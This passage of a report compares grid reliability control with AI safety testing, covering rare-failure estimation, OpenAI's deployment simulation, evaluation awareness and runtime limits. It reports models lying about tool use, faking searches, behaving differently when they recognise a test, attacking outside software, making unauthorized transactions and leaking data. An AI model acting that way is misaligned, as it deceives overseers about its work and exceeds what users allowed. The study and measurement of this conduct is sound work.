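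The Alignment Research Center argues that even a rough estimate could expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of deliberate harm would be small but much higher than an honest model's. The idea is appealing but far from a working tool. In the experiments the proposal mentions, the method had not beaten importance sampling. Fitting each layer's distribution to typical inputs can also miss features that matter only in rare catastrophes, and nobody knows how to build the detector the method needs.

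### Estimates and certificates

| Method | Randomness covered | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain testing with Clopper–Pearson | Prompts, responses or both | Responses | Certified upper limit, at a stated confidence |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Model weights | Estimate |
| Learned sampling (Kim and colleagues) | Versions of a problem, and responses | Responses | Estimate with an approximate confidence interval |
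| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Artificial prompts | Responses | Estimate |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | Forecast |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Responses to one prompt | Model weights | Certain lower bound |
| Analysis of internals (Alignment Research Center) | Inputs | Model weights | Estimate, still experimental |

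Only plain testing can certify that a model meets its limit, and importance sampling can't easily replace it. A developer could guard against missing unexpected kinds of failure by drawing half the responses from the original model and half from the unsafe version. Every harmful response is then at least half as likely in the mixture as in the original. Even if no harmful response turns up, certifying a limit of one in a million takes 6 million draws, twice as many as plain testing. Importance sampling saves work when the developer knows roughly where the failures are, but a certificate also has to cover failures nobody has thought of.

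The faster methods are therefore most useful before the final test. If importance sampling shows that a common prompt has a high query risk, or a tree search proves it, the developer can reject the model without running 3 million tests. Once these methods stop finding problems, the developer can draw a fresh random sample of recent prompts and run the full test. Prompts found by the faster methods cannot count towards the 3 million, because the developer chose them for being likely to fail.

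## Checking the limit in operation

A test result covers only the inputs that the tester sampled, so someone still has to check the limit during operation and correct the system when conditions differ from the forecast. Grid operators do this continuously. AI developers have started to do it, but they have fewer ways to correct an error in time.

### How a grid corrects a bad forecast

When supply falls short of demand, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. At first the missing energy comes out of the rotating machines. If they store kinetic energy E and the shortfall is ΔP, the frequency f falls at a rate of

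ΔP × f / (2E)

NESO, Britain's grid operator, wants to keep at least 102 gigajoules of this stored energy. With that much, a sudden loss of 1,800 MW of supply would lower the frequency by 0.44 Hz per second. Without any response, the frequency would fall in under three seconds to 48.8 Hz, where Britain starts disconnecting customers.

Operators have four kinds of correction:

1. Batteries and power stations automatically change their output. In continental Europe this typically takes up to 30 seconds. It stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to 50 Hz.
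2. Slower reserves restore the frequency and free the fast ones for the next disturbance. ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes control computers that measure the imbalance every 4 to 10 seconds and send out new instructions.
3. The operator redispatches, meaning that it changes the schedule itself. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, notes that this can also happen in advance, for example by turning down the largest generator so that losing it would matter less.
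4. As a last resort, relays cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

Britain had to disconnect demand on 9 August 2019. The UK government's *GB Power System* (2019) reports that the grid lost about 2,100 MW after a lightning strike, while the operator held only 1,000 MW of response. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and TNEI's *National Grid Power Outage Report Published* puts the disconnected demand at 931 MW. The frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes, and everyone had power again by 6.30pm, according to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*

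Utility Week's *Frequency response performance 'inadequate'* (2020) reports that reserve providers delivered 14% less than they should have within ten seconds. MacIver's *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (2021) found that a better response could have spared the 1.1 million customers who lost power. Bell also questions whether disconnection still works as intended, because disconnecting a district now disconnects its solar panels and wind turbines too.

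All of this depends on grid frequency, a single number that changes within seconds of any imbalance, whatever the cause. Language models have no such number, and a judge can flag only the kinds of violation it recognizes.

### Comparing predicted with realized violations

Operators also check their limits over longer periods. In continental Europe, the frequency may be more than 0.05 Hz away from 50 Hz for up to 15,000 minutes a year, or 2.9% of the time. The total for 2025 was 13,922 minutes. The grid exceeded this limit in 2023. When that happens, the rules require operators to analyse the causes and propose remedies.

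A small test shows whether a miss could be bad luck. Suppose the operator of the example line permits a 1% chance of an overload and counts 30 overloads in 1,000 hours, when it expected 10. If the schedule exactly met the limit and the hours were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be

Σ C(1000, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 30 to 1,000

This is about one in 5 million, so the schedule is almost certainly breaking its limit. Even 16 overloads would be suspicious, since a schedule at the limit has less than a 5% chance of 16 or more. But an operator who repeats the check every 1,000 hours and reacts to 16 or more overloads will have about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm each year.

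Overloads also tend to cluster. If they come in runs of ten hours, 30 overloads make up only three runs, when the operator expected one. That has an 8% chance of happening by luck.

Once convinced that the margin is too small, the operator can revise it. If errors are normally distributed, a 3% overload rate means that their standard deviation is 12.4 MW instead of 10 MW. The margin needed to keep the overload rate at 1% grows from 23.3 to 28.8 MW, and the highest allowed forecast flow drops from 76.7 to 71.2 MW.

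The same arithmetic applies to the example assistant, which has ten violations a day at its limit. If the judge caught every violation, a tripled rate would be obvious within a day.

Rare events are much harder to check. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) discusses failures in which several generators stop almost at once. NESO used to assume that a large loss of this kind happened once in 20 years, but its 2025 analysis assumes 0.73 a year, about 15 times as often. NESO cites the loss of three units totalling 1,800 MW on 14 March 2025 as support, and proposes buying another 200 MW of fast response. For the very largest losses, six years of data suggested a rate of one in 272 years, but NESO used one in 30 to be cautious. Six years is too short a period to distinguish between those rates. Bell, who reviewed the original analysis for the regulator, supported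 its general approach but found the evidence for its probabilities unclear.

Ordinary forecast errors can grow too. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), by a critic of NESO, puts Britain's average demand forecast error at 640 MW from April 2021 onwards and 800 MW in 2026. If the distribution of errors kept its shape, the margin for them should grow by a quarter. *How Britain Narrowly Escaped A Grid Blackout In June 2026* (Posch, 2026) reports that on 23 June 2026, during a heatwave, the day-ahead error exceeded the 1,400 MW that NESO must hold against its largest single loss, and the frequency fell to 49.657 Hz. NESO denies that there was any risk of a blackout (*UK grid operator denies blackout risks during extreme heat event*, 2026). The day-ahead error overstates the problem somewhat, because NESO updates its forecasts during the day.

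### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has made a similar comparison for its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
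3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have an automatic judge count the known kinds.
4. Freeze the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 used to check the forecasts. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data.

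The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The team froze its first forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and froze new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were blind but came too late to inform the release decision.

Across three releases, two of them analysed in retrospect, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the usual order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88, while using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

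It is harder to predict whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that earlier models handled badly, was right in 7 of the 13. Three of its six misses were on extremist content, where the test had found no failures in any model and so could not predict a direction.

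Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Its accuracy on the larger changes is useful, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

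Four of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how uneven the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have thought from the simulation that the model was well within the limit.

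### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues traced the errors by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This splits each error into two factors:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / own-replay rate) × (own-replay rate / forecast)

The first factor comes from unrealistic tools and software for running the model, and the second from changes in what people say to the new model. Most of the largest errors came from the first factor, without which the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team had run the model through different software from ChatGPT's. It suspects this difference caused most of the mismatch and has since corrected it.

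This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot control what people ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar, and a model with new abilities could change the conversations far more.

Testing agents that use tools remains difficult because a tool's output depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very harm under study. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. A judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the imitator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool outputs and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the runs apart.

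OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it could not check the assistant's limit of one in a million. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common still to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their search needs ten examples to notice a new kind, and 700,000 conversations are nearly certain to contain ten only if it occurs at a rate of at least about 1 in 35,000.

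Outsiders can run a less accurate version of this check using public data. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a dataset from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### When a model recognizes a test

A power transformer heats up the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. A language model may learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

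Suppose a model commits a violation once in a million replies when it classifies a conversation as a test, and once in 10,000 otherwise. If it correctly classifies 99% of test conversations, testing will show about two violations per million replies. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, users will see about 95 per million.

Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of conversation with GPT-5.2. The last column gives the range over several groups of traditional tests.

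| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The simulation looks much like real use here, but GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, which is the easiest case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer simulation on 54,218 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

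If awareness prevented violations in a random 9.6% of tasks, the measured rate would be only about 10% too low. But the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in only 0.063% of tasks, so awareness could hide most of the violations if the model becomes suspicious mainly when a task tempts it to misbehave. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither Astra nor its predecessor mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This comparison helps, though a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

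The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from experiments that manipulate it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it acted less as it does in tests and more as it does in ordinary use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested a model built for research, which produces a marker when it behaves as if in a test. Adding a statement that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common, and adding a statement that it was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. A few words can therefore change this model's behaviour, but because it was built for research, the result is little guide to how often released models do the same.

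Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. UK AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulated security challenges, and that its reasoning often considered whether the environment was fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is fake, the test overstates the danger. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning showed test awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were weak evidence either way.

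### Correcting the limit after every observation

Real traffic avoids most of this problem, and a developer can use it to adjust a safeguard continuously. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method for this in 2021, called *adaptive conformal inference*. On the example line, the operator keeps a working limit that starts at ε, or 1%. Each hour it sets the margin that, judging by recent errors, gives that chance of an overload. It then applies

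new working limit = old working limit + η × (ε − v)

where v is 1 after an overload and 0 otherwise, and η (eta) is a step size. With η at 0.005, an hour without an overload raises the working limit by 0.005 percentage points, and an overload lowers it by 0.495 points, which is 99 times as much.

Suppose three overloads happen in quick succession. The first lowers the working limit to 0.505%, which raises the margin from 23.3 to 25.7 MW if errors are normally distributed. The second lowers the limit to 0.01% and raises the margin to 37 MW. The third takes the limit below zero, so the operator must take the line out of service for about 97 hours to make an overload impossible.

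An overload can happen only while the working limit is above zero, so the working limit never falls below −η. After T hours it equals ε + η × (εT − number of overloads). Together these give

number of overloads < εT + ε/η + 1

There can be at most 12 overloads in 1,000 hours. Unlike the guarantee for a fixed threshold, this guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution of errors. It holds even if past errors are misleading or an opponent chooses each new error.

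For the assistant, with ε and η both set to one in a million, the formula allows at most 11 violations in the first 10 million requests. But after two violations close together, the assistant would have to refuse the next million requests, about 2.4 hours of traffic. An attacker could cause this. The judge must also detect each violation before the next request arrives, because the rule does not react to violations the judge misses. And the guarantee covers only the total, so all 11 violations could affect the same vulnerable group.

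### Harms that cannot be undone

Adaptive conformal inference learns from violations, so some have to happen before it can adjust. That is acceptable for a power line that heats up slowly and for many of an AI agent's mistakes, but not for every kind of harm.

| Harm | Possible correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes files | Restore a backup | Work done since the backup is gone |
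| An agent gives another program too much access | Revoke the access | Whatever the program did in the meantime |
| An agent uploads a password | Change the password | Any use before the change |
| An agent uploads personal data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies that nobody can trace |
| An assistant explains how to make a weapon | None | The reader's knowledge |

The first four are realistic. OpenAI's monitor treats deleting cloud data without approval and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services as serious misbehaviour. In one of the simulated tasks, Astra gave a recurring agent broader permissions than it needed.

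Developers can make some of these harms reversible by adding a delay. A storage system can keep deleted files for a month, and a payment system can hold transfers for an hour. An agent can also ask the user for approval before acting. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of runs. That rate fell to 7.4% when the model was given a policy on when to pause for approval. The policy reduced data leaks less, from 14.1% to 8.8%.

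A cautious release also limits the damage. NESO plans to lower its minimum stored energy in stages, so that it can pause or reverse the change if the frequency becomes less stable. A developer could send 1% of the assistant's traffic to a new model. At the permitted rate, the new model would cause one violation every ten days instead of ten a day, but the developer would need 100 days to gather as much evidence as full traffic provides in one day.

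None of this helps once someone has read dangerous instructions. The developer has to stop the response before it reaches the reader, and cannot count on later corrections to bring the average back within the limit. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot even switch the model off, because other people have copies.
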